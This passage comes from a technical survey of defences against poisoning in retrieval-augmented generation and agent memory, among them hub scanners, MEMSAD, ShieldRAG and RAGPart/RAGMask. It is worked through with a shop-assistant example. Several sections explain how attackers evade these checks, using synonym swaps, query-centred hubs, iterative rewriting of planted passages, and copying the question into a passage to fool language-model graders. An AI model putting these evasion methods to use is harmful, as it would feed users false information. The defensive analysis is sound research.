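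The scanner then converts each count into a z-score, which measures how far the count is from the normal level in units of the usual spread. Suppose the shop samples 1,000 questions, and seven of its pages appear in the results for 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 300 of them. The ordinary z-score uses the mean, 52.7, and the standard deviation, 101. The page with 300 hits scores only (300 − 52.7) / 101 = 2.4, because its own count inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

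The scanner avoids this by using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). The median count is 12. The seven counts differ from it by 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 288, and the median of these differences, the MAD, is 2. By convention, a factor of 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation, so the score is

z = (300 − 12) / (1.4826 × 2) ≈ 97

Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

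This formula needs an adjustment for a large corpus. If the shop had a million pages, 10,000 queries with 20 results each could return at most 200,000 of them. Most pages would have no hits, so the median and the MAD would both be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Pathak and Sharma set a minimum for the spread in their topic-by-topic version of the score. Li and colleagues use a simpler rule based on the median, which they calculate only over vectors with at least one hit.

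The scanner also measures whether a page's hits come from many topics. It sorts the sample queries into n topics and calculates the entropy of the hits, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n

where pᵢ is the share of the page's hits that come from topic i. With four topics, a page that gets a quarter of its hits from each scores 1, and a page that gets 97% from one topic and 1% from each of the others scores 0.12. Hubs that the researchers had designed to attract all kinds of questions scored 0.92, while hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06. In a test with ten hubs of the general kind, hit counts alone placed eight of them among the ten highest-scoring items, and adding entropy brought in the other two.

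The scanner also adds random noise to the queries and measures how many of a page's hits remain. By default, it gives a higher suspicion score to pages that keep their hits. Noise changed hit counts by less than 4% for hubs the researchers made by step-by-step optimisation, but by up to 68% for hubs they made by averaging document vectors, which is close to the Black-Hole method. Ordinary pages also tend to lose hits under noise, so this signal may not help much against hubs made by averaging.

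The main tests used three corpora of about 5,000 items each, two of images and one of financial text. Habler and colleagues report recall, the share of planted hubs found, at a given alert budget. The budget is the share of the corpus that a person reviews. Each image corpus contained ten planted hubs. At a budget of 0.2%, the reviewer saw the ten highest-scoring items, nine of which were hubs, so recall was 90%. At 0.4%, the reviewer saw twenty items, including all ten hubs. In the financial corpus, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. These are good results, but with ten hubs, one miss changes recall by ten percentage points.

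In a corpus of a million passages, a budget of 0.2% would mean 2,000 reviews, so a fixed cut-off may be more practical. When the researchers scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planted hubs, 99.9% scored below 5 and none of those within the alert budget reached 10. The hubs planted in the small corpora scored between 13 and 17. A cut-off of 10 would separate the two groups, but scores may not carry over from one corpus to another. An operator can check this by planting a few harmless test hubs in its own corpus.

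The method also works less well when hubs make up much of the corpus, because they shift the median and the spread that define normal. Habler and colleagues tested this on five corpora. The AUROC of the hit-count score was 1.00 on all five with up to 2% hubs, but with 10% hubs it ranged from 0.76 on computer code to 1.00 on one of the image sets.

Counting hits would not find passage C. The forged policy competes only for questions about the return period, so its count would be similar to that of any other page on returns. Pathak and Sharma explicitly exclude attacks on a single question from the scope of their hub check.

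### The choice of probes

Instead of finding hubs, a defender can change the space so that being near the centre is no longer an advantage. Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing this against the Black-Hole Attack. Z-score normalisation rescales the numbers by their average and spread. Centring subtracts the corpus average from every vector, then scales the result to length 1. The third method, noHub, repositions all the vectors to spread them more evenly. The results below are for HotpotQA, and recall is the share of the right results that the search still returns in its top ten.

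| Method | Malicious share of the top ten | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 83% | 86% |
| Centring | 1.7% | 59% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 5% |

The malicious share was 77% without any of these methods, so z-score normalisation gave no protection. Centring suppressed the attack but lost about two in five of the correct results. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions it kept 77% and 67% of them, with a malicious share of 10–12%. Few operators would accept losing that many correct results every day to prevent an attack that may never happen.

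Li and colleagues also tried a filter that counts hits and leaves the space unchanged. They grouped the stored vectors into clusters and took 0.1% of each cluster's vectors as probes to stand in for questions. They counted how often each stored vector was among a probe's nearest neighbours and removed every vector with more than twice the median count. The next table shows the malicious share of the top ten before and after filtering, for two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker calculates the cluster centres from the stored documents, and in the other, from public collections of questions.

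| Question set | Centres of documents | Centres of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% → 1.5% | 39% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% → 1.6% | 81% → 68% |

The filter worked well against centres of documents, with recall staying at about 95%, but did almost nothing against centres of questions on HotpotQA. Questions are mostly short, while documents consist of longer statements, and embedding models tend to place the two in somewhat different regions. A malicious vector among the questions is close to what users will ask but far from the document vectors used as probes, so the probes seldom retrieve it and its hit count stays low.

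SeCon-RAG, a set of defences for RAG, includes a filter with the same weakness. The filter divides the corpus into clusters and flags vectors that lie suspiciously close to a cluster's centre, the reverse of an ordinary outlier test. Li and colleagues found that, with 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the malicious vectors at centres of documents but 13.5% of those at centres of questions.

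The probes should therefore resemble the questions users ask. The shop could take them from its search logs, remove personal details and add questions about products customers have rarely asked about. A new system has no logs, but its operator can use public question sets, as the attacker did. Cisco's scanner used only document vectors and cluster centres in its main tests, so operators who have real questions should add them.

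The danger varies between corpora. In the financial corpus, Cisco's scanner found all five hubs with probes drawn from documents, even though Habler and colleagues had optimised those hubs to attract questions. Li and colleagues tried the question-based attack on 14 datasets, and it had little effect on the four where questions and documents lay close together. An operator can check whether they lie close together in a given corpus by comparing the vectors of some real questions with those of the documents.

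### Whether to scan topic by topic

A hub aimed at one topic, such as warranties, may attract most questions about that topic and hardly any others, so its total number of hits may look ordinary. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether counting hits separately for each topic helps.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs aimed at a single topic in a corpus that also contained 15 harmless hubs, which came up for questions of every kind. When they scanned all topics together, the ten highest-scoring items were all harmless hubs. They found all ten planted hubs when they used only queries about the targeted topic.

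However, the global scan's AUROC was 0.995, so on average a planted hub outranked 99.5% of the harmless items. If the corpus had about 5,000 items, like the others in the study, about 25 harmless items would rank above a typical planted hub, enough to keep it out of the top ten. The researchers also blame the short list and say that the planted hubs were not invisible to the scan.

A longer list would probably have caught most of them without a topic scan. The topic scan also benefited from the researchers knowing where to look. An operator who didn't might have to review ten items for each of 40 topics, which is as much work as reviewing a global list of 400.

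Pathak and Sharma, in June 2026, found no reliable benefit from topic scans. Their check runs at ingestion, before a passage becomes searchable, so a hub has no time to do harm between two scans. The operator keeps a set of test questions and records, for each one, the similarity of the tenth-best passage in the corpus. A new passage that exceeds this value would enter the top ten for that question. The score is the share of test questions for which this happens:

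h = (test questions whose top ten the passage would enter) / (all test questions)

The check holds a passage for review if h exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of ordinary documents. The threshold was 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 test questions. The check added about 3% to the time needed to ingest a passage.

To test whether topics matter, Pathak and Sharma divided 100,000 financial and biomedical passages into 500 topics and compared this global score with a separate z-score for each topic. They optimised hubs to attract one topic and penalised them, to varying degrees, for attracting others. The attack and the check used different questions.

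| Penalty | Questions on the target topic that retrieve the hub | All questions that retrieve it | Found by global score | Found by topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | almost 0% | 35.5% | 34.2% |

Increasing the penalty made the hubs harder to detect but also less effective on the target topic. Once the penalty was high enough that the global score missed most of the hubs, they had little effect. The topic score gave no reliable benefit with any of five embedding models or on a second corpus of 100,000 general texts. Averaged over five runs, the global score detected 91% of hubs made of actual text, and the topic score detected 85%.

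Pathak and Sharma attribute this to embedding models crowding their vectors into a narrow cone. The directions of different topics overlap so much that moving a vector closer to most questions on one topic also moves it closer to questions on others.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies selected items differently. Habler and colleagues reviewed a fixed number of items, so harmless hubs could push malicious ones off the list. Pathak and Sharma flagged every passage above a threshold, so one passage couldn't displace another. They also ran Cisco's scanner on their own data, and it found every hub both with and without topics. That shows the scanner works on a larger text corpus, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the global scan had already found every hub before the topic scan could add any.

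The data also differ. Habler and colleagues worked mostly with images and a model that places images and captions in one space, where topics may overlap less than in text. But a text corpus can also contain an isolated topic. In a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 questions, a hub could attract questions on that topic and evade detection by both scores that Pathak and Sharma tested. The topic score did worse than the global score there because legitimate papers in such a narrow field are also retrieved for many of the same questions. The embedding model matters too. With one version of E5, the global score found only 58% of the hubs aimed at a topic, and the topic score again added nothing.

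For most text corpora, the evidence favours a global threshold, with enough test questions on every important subject. Topic scans are still useful for investigation, for example when customers report strange answers about warranties and the operator knows where to look.

### A glossary page

Some legitimate pages are hubs. Suppose the page with 300 hits in the earlier example is the shop's glossary, which defines words such as "refund", "exchange" and "warranty". An outlier test would pass it because it has much in common with other pages. Cisco's scanner would give it a z-score of 97 for its hits, and a high entropy because questions on many topics retrieve it. The ingestion check would hold it for review because it enters the top ten for 30% of questions, above the threshold of 0.07%.

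Counting hits by topic would also flag the general glossary, because 300 hits spread over the topics would make it unusually common in each of them. Cisco's scanner has another topic test, which flags pages that are much more common in one topic than in the rest. That test would pass the general glossary but could flag a specialised one that explains only warranty terms.

Most glossary pages are retrieved for fewer questions than this one. Pathak and Sharma collected 1,500 passages that give definitions or overviews, and their global score flagged 1.1% of them, about the same rate as for random documents. Their topic score flagged 33% with one small embedding model. But among the 1% of passages retrieved for the most questions, the global score flagged 86% in the first corpus and 94% in the second, although nobody had planted them.

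A false-positive rate of about 1% can therefore be misleading. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, it means roughly 1,000 false alarms. In this study, most of them would have been on the pages the system used most, so automatically deleting flagged pages would have removed the glossary first.

The operator can't tell a legitimate hub from a planted one by hit counts, so they have to check where the page came from. The shop can approve the glossary once, record its hash and exempt that exact version from the hub check. The exemption should end when the text changes, because a false sentence in the glossary would reach the model for 30% of customers' questions.

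## When a passage fits the question too well

A poisoned passage aimed at one question is hard to spot from hit counts, but it still has to outrank the ordinary pages about that question. A shop's returns page, for example, covers many cases, so it seldom matches any single question very closely. An attacker who knows the question can write a passage to match it. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) argues that injected texts therefore tend to be unusually similar to the question, and its method removes retrieved texts above a chosen percentile of similarity.

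### Comparing a new entry with recent questions

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, applies the idea to AI agents that save notes between conversations and find them later by vector search. MEMSAD runs before an entry joins the memory. Nobody has asked the targeted question yet, so the program compares the entry with a rolling list of recent queries. For an entry c and recent queries q₁ to qₘ, the score is

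s(c) = ½ × (highest cos(c, qᵢ)) + ½ × (average cos(c, qᵢ))

The first half responds to an entry aimed at one question, and the second to an entry that attracts many. The program also scores a set of known good entries and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It rejects the new entry if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where the operator chooses κ. Gowda's main tests use κ = 2.

Suppose the shop's assistant is an agent of this kind, and its recent queries were about the return period, opening hours and delivery costs. Five known good entries score 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.70. The cosines with the return question come from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

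| New entry | Return period | Opening hours | Delivery costs | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged policy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Real policy | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Postage page | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

MEMSAD would reject both the forged policy and the real one. With κ = 2.3, the cut-off would be 0.73 and only the forgery would fail, but the shop can't know in advance that this value would work.

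### The coupling theorem

An attacker who knows about the check will try to rewrite the entry so that it looks less suspicious and still ranks high. Gowda proves that this can't work under certain conditions. The theorem has four premises:

1. Every vector has length 1, and its similarity to a query changes smoothly as the vector moves.
2. The targeted question is in the list of recent queries, and the entry is closer to it than to any other query there. Call this cosine R.
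3. Suspicion D depends only on R and always rises with it, so D = g(R), where the slope g′ is positive.
4. The attacker makes a small, continuous change to the entry's vector.

By the chain rule,

∇D = g′(R) × ∇R

The gradient ∇ of a quantity points in the direction in which it rises fastest. Because g′ is positive, the gradients of suspicion and similarity point the same way, so any small change that lowers one also lowers the other. By the theorem's converse, if suspicion ever falls while similarity rises, there is a continuous path to a vector that ranks high and passes the check.

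Gowda concludes that an attacker who evades detection must accept a lower retrieval rank. Strictly, the attacker must accept lower similarity, and a passage can lose some similarity and still be retrieved. If the attacker weakens the forged policy until its cosine with the return question is 0.86, its score falls to 0.69 and it passes. It now ranks below the real policy but above the postage page, so a model that reads two passages still reads it. Gowda also states that detection is certain when the poisoned entry's similarity to the question exceeds that of the best known good entry by more than κσ plus an allowance for calibration error. Here κσ is 0.20, so if the real policy is among the known good entries, the forgery could meet this condition only with a cosine above 1.09, which is impossible.

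The score that MEMSAD uses in practice also violates the third premise, because half of it depends on the other queries. Suppose the attacker keeps the forged policy's cosine with the return question at 0.95 but lowers its cosines with the other two queries to 0.20 and 0.10. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.68, and the entry passes while remaining just as similar to its target. Gowda acknowledges that the exact link holds only for the highest cosine. Gowda argues that a weaker link still holds if the two halves of the score don't strongly oppose each other, but that condition doesn't rule out this example.

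The limit Gowda stresses most is that attackers change whole words, so the vector moves in discrete steps. If swapping one word for a synonym moves the vector by at most ε, then r swaps change both similarity and suspicion by at most rε. In the experiments, about five swaps changed them by at most 0.02. That is usually too little to affect the ranking, but it can move an entry from just above the cut-off to below it. The forged policy, at 0.75, would still fail. Gowda says that such jumps bypass the theorem. But for a score based on the highest cosine alone, even a jump can't lower suspicion without lowering similarity, and the swaps work because the loss of similarity is too small to affect the ranking.

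### How well MEMSAD detected planted entries

The main experiment used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders and user preferences, with 50 known good entries for calibration and 100 targeted questions. Gowda tested three published attacks.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Planted entries | Questions that retrieved one | Detected by MEMSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Writing to the memory | 5 | 100% | 0% |
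| MINJA | Asking the agent questions | 10 | 14% | 40% |
| InjecMEM | A single interaction | 15 | 7% | 20% |

AgentPoison adds a trigger, a special string of words, to the questions it targets. When the recent queries included the trigger, MEMSAD detected every planted entry. But an operator would have such queries only after someone had used the trigger. Gowda also reports perfect detection for a combination of defences, but one of them, a hidden statistical mark on the operator's own entries, achieved this by itself in the simulation.

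MEMSAD rejected no good entries in the main experiment, but a separate test showed that this result depends heavily on the query list. MEMSAD rejected 9–14% of good entries with recent queries from the same domain as the memory, 37% when only half the queries matched, and 95% with random queries. A new assistant has few recent queries, and a hostile user can fill the list with misleading ones.

In a memory of 200 entries, lowering κ from 2 to 1 raised detection of InjecMEM from 40% to 80%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from zero to 10%.

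Gowda then gave an attacker full knowledge of the cut-off and more than 60 pairs of synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the planted entries evaded detection, with no measurable loss of retrieval. Another table in the paper shows MEMSAD still detecting 80% of MINJA's entries after synonym swaps, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% evasion rate for the same attack. An extended version of MEMSAD that also examines letter patterns detected 40% of InjecMEM's entries after the swaps, while the original detected none.

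### Word overlap with the question

A check can also compare the words themselves. ShieldRAG, the defence by Wei and colleagues, starts with a query-time filter that gives each retrieved passage a BM25 score, a standard measure from keyword search:

score = Σ W(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × ℓ/L))

The sum runs over the words t of the question. For each word, f is the number of times it appears in the passage, ℓ is the passage's length, and L is the average length of the retrieved passages. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. The weight W(t) is higher for words that few of the retrieved passages contain. If a word appears once in a passage of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds W(t) to the sum.

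The filter keeps passages that score between −1.5 and 2.0. Scores can be negative because common words can have negative weights. One standard formula for a word's weight is W = ln((n − d + 0.5) / (d + 0.5)), where n is the number of retrieved passages and d is the number that contain the word. With five passages, a word found in one of them has a weight of 1.10, and a word found in all five has a weight of −2.40.

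The upper bound is meant to remove passages stuffed with the question's words. The lower bound is meant to remove passages that match the question's vector but share few of its words, as can happen when text is optimised against the embedding model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) similarly found that hybrid retrieval, which combines vector search with keyword search, stopped all attacks optimised only against the vectors, but attacks optimised against both searches still succeeded 20–44% of the time.

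Wei and colleagues tested each bound as part of the full ShieldRAG system, which also runs a second retrieval round. They used Llama-3.1-8B, five poisoned passages per question and a mix of three attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of correct answers when the corpus contains no poisoned passages.

| Question set | Lower bound only | Upper bound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
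| HotpotQA | 24% / 60% | 22% / 58% | 14% / 63% |
| MS MARCO | 18% / 87% | 16% / 86% | 10% / 90% |
| Natural Questions | 12% / 84% | 11% / 83% | 5% / 87% |

On Natural Questions, attack success without the filter was also 12%, so neither bound had much effect alone. Surprisingly, the stricter filter gave more correct answers on a clean corpus. Each set had only 100 questions, so the differences of three to five points represent only three to five questions, although they go the same way in all three sets. Wei and colleagues don't report how many good passages the filter removes.

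In another test of the filter, the attacker knew both bounds. GPT-4o rewrote the poisoned passages for 100 HotpotQA questions and received the new score after each attempt. The attacker could make up to ten attempts per question, spread over five passages.

| Rewriting attempts | Poisoned passages kept per question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 25% |
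| 10 | 2.27 | 27% |

Wei and colleagues see diminishing returns after five attempts, but ten attempts allow only two rewrites per passage, and fewer than half of the planted passages were getting through by then. An attacker who made more attempts could probably do better. The rest of ShieldRAG kept attack success fairly low even as the filter weakened, so these results are better evidence about the whole system than about the word-overlap bounds.

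### Splitting or masking the passage

An attacker can make an unrelated page retrievable by adding a few sentences that match the question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) describes two ways to test whether a match depends on those sentences.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, usually five, and embeds each one separately. In one version, it averages the vectors of every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document. It then runs ten searches, each using one of these vectors from every document, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Suppose an attacker adds the customer's question to a page about garden furniture. The fragment with the question has a dot product of 0.9 with the question's vector, and the other four have 0.1. Six of the ten groups contain the added fragment, but each of them scores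 only (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37. A genuine page about returns whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above it in every search.

The attacker can add the question to more fragments. If two fragments contain it, three of the ten groups include both and average 0.63, so the garden page beats the genuine page in those three searches but loses the other seven. Pathmanathan and colleagues derive conditions under which the majority vote removes such a page, assuming that one poisoned fragment is never enough to win a search. They note that the usual guarantee for majority votes doesn't hold when the system keeps several documents, because a page that never comes first can still collect enough votes to stay on the list.

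After the customer asks a question, RAGMask retrieves more passages than the model will read and divides each one into short segments of tokens (words or pieces of words). It hides one segment at a time and recalculates the passage's similarity to the question. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by a set amount δ or more, RAGMask discards that segment. It then ranks the passages again using the remaining text. With ten-token segments, a 200-token passage needs 20 extra embeddings, so RAGMask takes longer at query time than RAGPart, which does most of its computation in advance.

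Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on Natural Questions and a set of financial questions. They made irrelevant documents retrievable in several ways, such as copying the question into them or having a trained language model rewrite them fluently. They counted an attack as successful if the system retrieved at least one poisoned document, even if it would not have changed the answer. The table gives results for Natural Questions without a defence, with RAGPart (groups of three) and with RAGMask. "Clean retrieval" is the share of questions for which the system found at least one relevant document.

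| Retriever | Clean retrieval | Copied question retrieved | Fluent rewrite retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% → 54% / 69% | 78% → 3% / 4% | 91% → 6% / 8% |
| ANCE | 55% → 18% / 35% | 68% → 0% / 8% | 79% → 3% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% → 76% / 80% | 73% → 0% / 9% | 81% → 7% / 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% → 49% / 59% | 63% → 2% / 4% | 70% → 5% / 7% |

Both methods stopped nearly all of these attacks, but RAGPart lost the relevant documents for 18–37% of all questions, and RAGMask lost them for 9–20%. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, but a shop would notice if its assistant stopped finding the right page for one customer in ten.

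The paper also labels the RAGMask runs with different segment lengths, one token for clean retrieval and ten for the attacks, so the two columns may come from different settings. A separate test on the financial questions varies both δ and the segment length. The next table gives its results for ten-token segments. Without a defence, clean retrieval was 74% and the fluent rewrites succeeded 95% of the time.

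| δ | Clean retrieval | Fluent rewrite retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

At δ = 0.05, RAGMask kept almost all of the clean retrieval and still stopped most of the attacks, so many operators may prefer that setting. In the last row, at δ = 0.5, the attack rate was 57% for every segment length tested, which suggests that masking removed nothing. If so, something else must explain the fall from 95% to 57%, and it may also contribute to the results in the other rows.

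### A good FAQ entry

All of these methods treat some kind of close match as a warning sign, but honest writers aim for close matches too. Suppose the shop adds this entry to its FAQ: "How many days do I have to return an item? You have 30 days from delivery." The entry repeats the customers' question word for word because the shop took the wording from them, and it is the best passage in the corpus for that question.

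MEMSAD would probably reject the new FAQ entry. If the entry's cosine is 0.97 with the return question and 0.40 and 0.30 with the other two queries, it scores 0.76, slightly more than the forged policy. Gowda does not discuss FAQ entries but does advise calibrating with queries that match the domain. The shop could also add some existing FAQ entries to its known good set. Adding three that score 0.76 would raise the cut-off from 0.70 to about 0.9, which would let the new entry pass, but also the forgery. Exempting very close matches would be worse, because suspicion would no longer rise with similarity and an attacker could qualify for the exemption by copying the question.

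ShieldRAG's filter would also remove the entry in many cases. Suppose two of the question's ten words, "to" and "return", appear in all five retrieved passages and the other eight appear only in the FAQ entry. If the entry is of average length, it scores at least 8 × 1.10 − 2 × 2.40 = 4.0, twice the upper bound. If four of the five passages repeat the whole question, every word has a weight of −1.10, and the entry scores far below the lower bound. Wei and colleagues do not address this case, although their second retrieval round uses reworded questions and may give the entry another chance.

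With RAGPart, the result depends on how the shop divides its pages. If the entry is its own passage, the fragments with the answer are also about returns, so the entry should still match the question after averaging. If it is one of ten entries on a long page about unrelated subjects, the page resembles the garden-furniture page with the added question, and RAGPart ranks it low for the same reason. Storing each question and answer as a separate passage would help, although a two-sentence entry doesn't split well into five fragments.

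RAGMask would hide the question, and the similarity would drop sharply. It would then rank the entry by "You have 30 days from delivery", which doesn't mention returns. The shop could reduce this problem by writing "You can return an item within 30 days of delivery", which matches the question by itself.

Two other methods look for differences between an honest match and a planted one. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) finds the words that contribute most to the match, hides them, and has a language model estimate how likely they are in that place. Strings optimised against the retriever look unnatural, while the words of an FAQ entry should pass. But a copied question is also natural text. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their documents with a copied question were slightly more predictable to a language model than the clean ones. *GRADA* (2025) ranks passages partly by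 how well they fit with the other retrieved passages, since a planted passage may match the question but not the genuinely relevant pages. The FAQ entry should rank well because it fits with the shop's returns policy.

If an attacker copies the shop's FAQ entry and changes 30 to 90, the words that match the question stay the same, so the forged entry survives splitting and masking equally well. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept this limit. Their methods are meant for irrelevant pages that someone has made retrievable, such as a product listing that a seller has altered to appear in unrelated searches. When a false passage answers the question directly, like one that places Mount Everest in Spain, they argue that the retriever can't detect that it is false. They leave that problem to checks at the generation stage or to retrievers trained on harder examples.

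The shop does know which FAQ entries it wrote, so it can exempt those exact versions by their hashes, as with the glossary, and send other very close matches to a reviewer. The forged entry would then reach the reviewer, who could compare its 90 days with the real policy.

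## Whether the passages are relevant and enough to answer from

A close match with the question shows at most that a passage is relevant. For the question about the return period, a relevance check should keep passage A (the policy page) and passage B (the postage page) and drop the job advertisement. A sufficiency check should accept A, with or without B, but reject B alone because it never states the period.

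An operator can test relevance one passage at a time, but sufficiency depends on the whole set. Suppose that on one page, sale items have half the usual return period, and another page gives the usual period as 30 days. A customer who asks about a sale item needs both pages to work out the answer, 15 days. A program that dropped every page that was insufficient on its own would remove both.

### Fixed cosine cut-offs

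The simplest relevance check keeps every passage whose cosine with the question reaches a fixed cut-off, such as 0.8. The right cut-off differs between embedding models, as the example of E5 showed. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* compared E5 with five other models, and a cut-off of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the same sentence pairs, depending on the model. People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

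*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) gives a similar example with stored questions. With the model all-MiniLM, a question's nearest neighbour passes a cut-off of 0.55 about half the time, but with gte-base practically any two questions pass it.

An operator can translate each model's cosines to a common scale by fitting a rising curve to pairs that people have rated. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* did this for six models. Before the translation, people considered 29–73% of the pairs accepted at 0.8 to be that similar, depending on the model. Afterwards, the range was 79–86%. But a rising curve never reverses the order of two passages, so an irrelevant passage that outranks a relevant one will still do so. The scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it, and two sentences can be similar without one answering the other, so the shop would need people to rate its own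 questions and passages.

The right cut-off also varies between questions, even with a single model. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried fixed cut-offs on NeuCLIR, a test collection for search. A cut-off of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant passages on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. Raising it to 0.60 reduced the average to 43%.

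The shop could have the same problem with different types of question. "How many days do I have to return an item?" closely resembles a sentence in the policy. "Can I return a heater I bought in the sale, and who pays the postage?" covers several subjects, so a page that answers only one part may have a much lower cosine similarity with the whole question. A cut-off that works for the short question could remove every useful page for the long one.

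### Reading the question and the passage together

An embedding model computes a passage's vector before anyone asks a question, so the same vector must serve every question. A cross-encoder takes the question and the passage as a single input and produces one relevance score. It can connect "how many days" with "30 days" in passage A, and it may score B lower because B gives no number of days. However, the system can't compute these scores in advance, and it has to run the model once for every candidate passage, as *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) explains. Systems therefore usually apply a cross-encoder only to passages found by a faster search.

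A general language model can also grade passages if a prompt describes the grades, but this is usually slower. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ran two language models and several embedding models on the same type of chip, and the embedding models were 2.5 to 736 times as fast. The paper places cross-encoders between the two. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) compared 22 re-ranking methods and found that those based on large language models did very well on familiar questions but were less consistent on new ones. Small models trained specifically for search offered a good balance of accuracy and speed.

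Language models tend to grade too generously. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that people had already graded. In yes-or-no tests, the models accepted 19–45% of all the passages against the human verdict and rejected 2–11% against it. Part of this comes from how relevance was defined, because people had used grades from 0 to 3 and grade 1, "related", counted as not relevant. Passage B might well get a 1, so accepting it would count as an error even though it is about what the customer asked.

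The models' confidence did not help find the errors, because it averaged over 95% for both right and wrong verdicts. Surface features also affected the grades. Shortening a passage tended to lower its grade even when the meaning stayed the same. When Yu and colleagues put the question at the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma gave most of them the top grade, although Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. An attacker who copies the question into a passage to get it retrieved may therefore also get it past a weak grader.

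People disagree about relevance too. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian test collection, experts differed by one grade on 28% of the passages they judged, and on another 18% some gave the lowest grade and others the highest. *TRUE* (2025) used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure the agreement between language models and people, and found values of about 0.20–0.45.

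Reports that language models can replace human graders are mostly about evaluating whole search systems, where errors on individual passages can average out, so they need not conflict with these results. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison in which human and model grades ranked search systems in much the same order overall, but agreed less on individual topics. A filter depends on individual grades, so one wrong grade can remove the only page with the answer.

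### Corrective RAG

With a single threshold, a system has to treat every uncertain passage as either good or bad. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, added a middle option. They trained a small model to score each retrieved passage from −1 to 1. The system then does one of three things:

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system uses the retrieved passages.
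- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web.
- Otherwise, it combines the retrieved text with web results.

For PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower one is almost at the bottom of the scale, so the system discards everything only when the evaluator scores all the passages as clearly irrelevant. Yan and colleagues added the middle option because, in early tests without it, the system depended too heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. The system also splits passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip and removes the irrelevant ones.

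Yan and colleagues call the first outcome "Correct", but the evaluator's score measures only how relevant the passages are, not whether they are true. The web search also brings in pages that have not gone through the operator's ingestion checks, so Yan and colleagues prefer sites such as Wikipedia. A shop might do better to search a second collection of its own or pass the question to an employee.

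In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) reran the method with the original evaluator and a different language model. The method answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for ordinary RAG. The gain may come partly from reading more text, because ordinary RAG used only the top-ranked document. The next table gives the results for each decision, before Yalavarthi added any outside search.

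| Decision | Share of questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Use the passages | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Combine | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Discard | 18.2% | 36.1% |

The 78.1% covers only questions for which the evaluator found a good passage. Yalavarthi calls this an improvement over ordinary RAG's 51.4%, but ordinary RAG would probably also do better on those questions. The effect of outside search is unclear. Adding Wikipedia results raised accuracy in the "combine" group to 23.0%, yet the paper reports lower overall accuracy with Wikipedia, 53.2%, and does not explain the discrepancy.

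The evaluator also seems to rely heavily on names. In nine examples that Yalavarthi examined word by word, a match between a name in the question and one in the passage raised the score most. For 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator most often chose to use the passages, but only 5% of the answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that those passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, like passage B. On science questions, which rarely contain a person's name, the evaluator put 88.3% in the middle group, so its three-way decision had almost no effect.

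### Conformal filtering

An operator can't tell from a threshold such as 0.59 how many relevant passages the filter will discard. With conformal filtering, the operator first chooses an acceptable loss and then calculates the threshold from it. The method works with any relevance score, including cosine similarity, a cross-encoder's output or a language model's grade.

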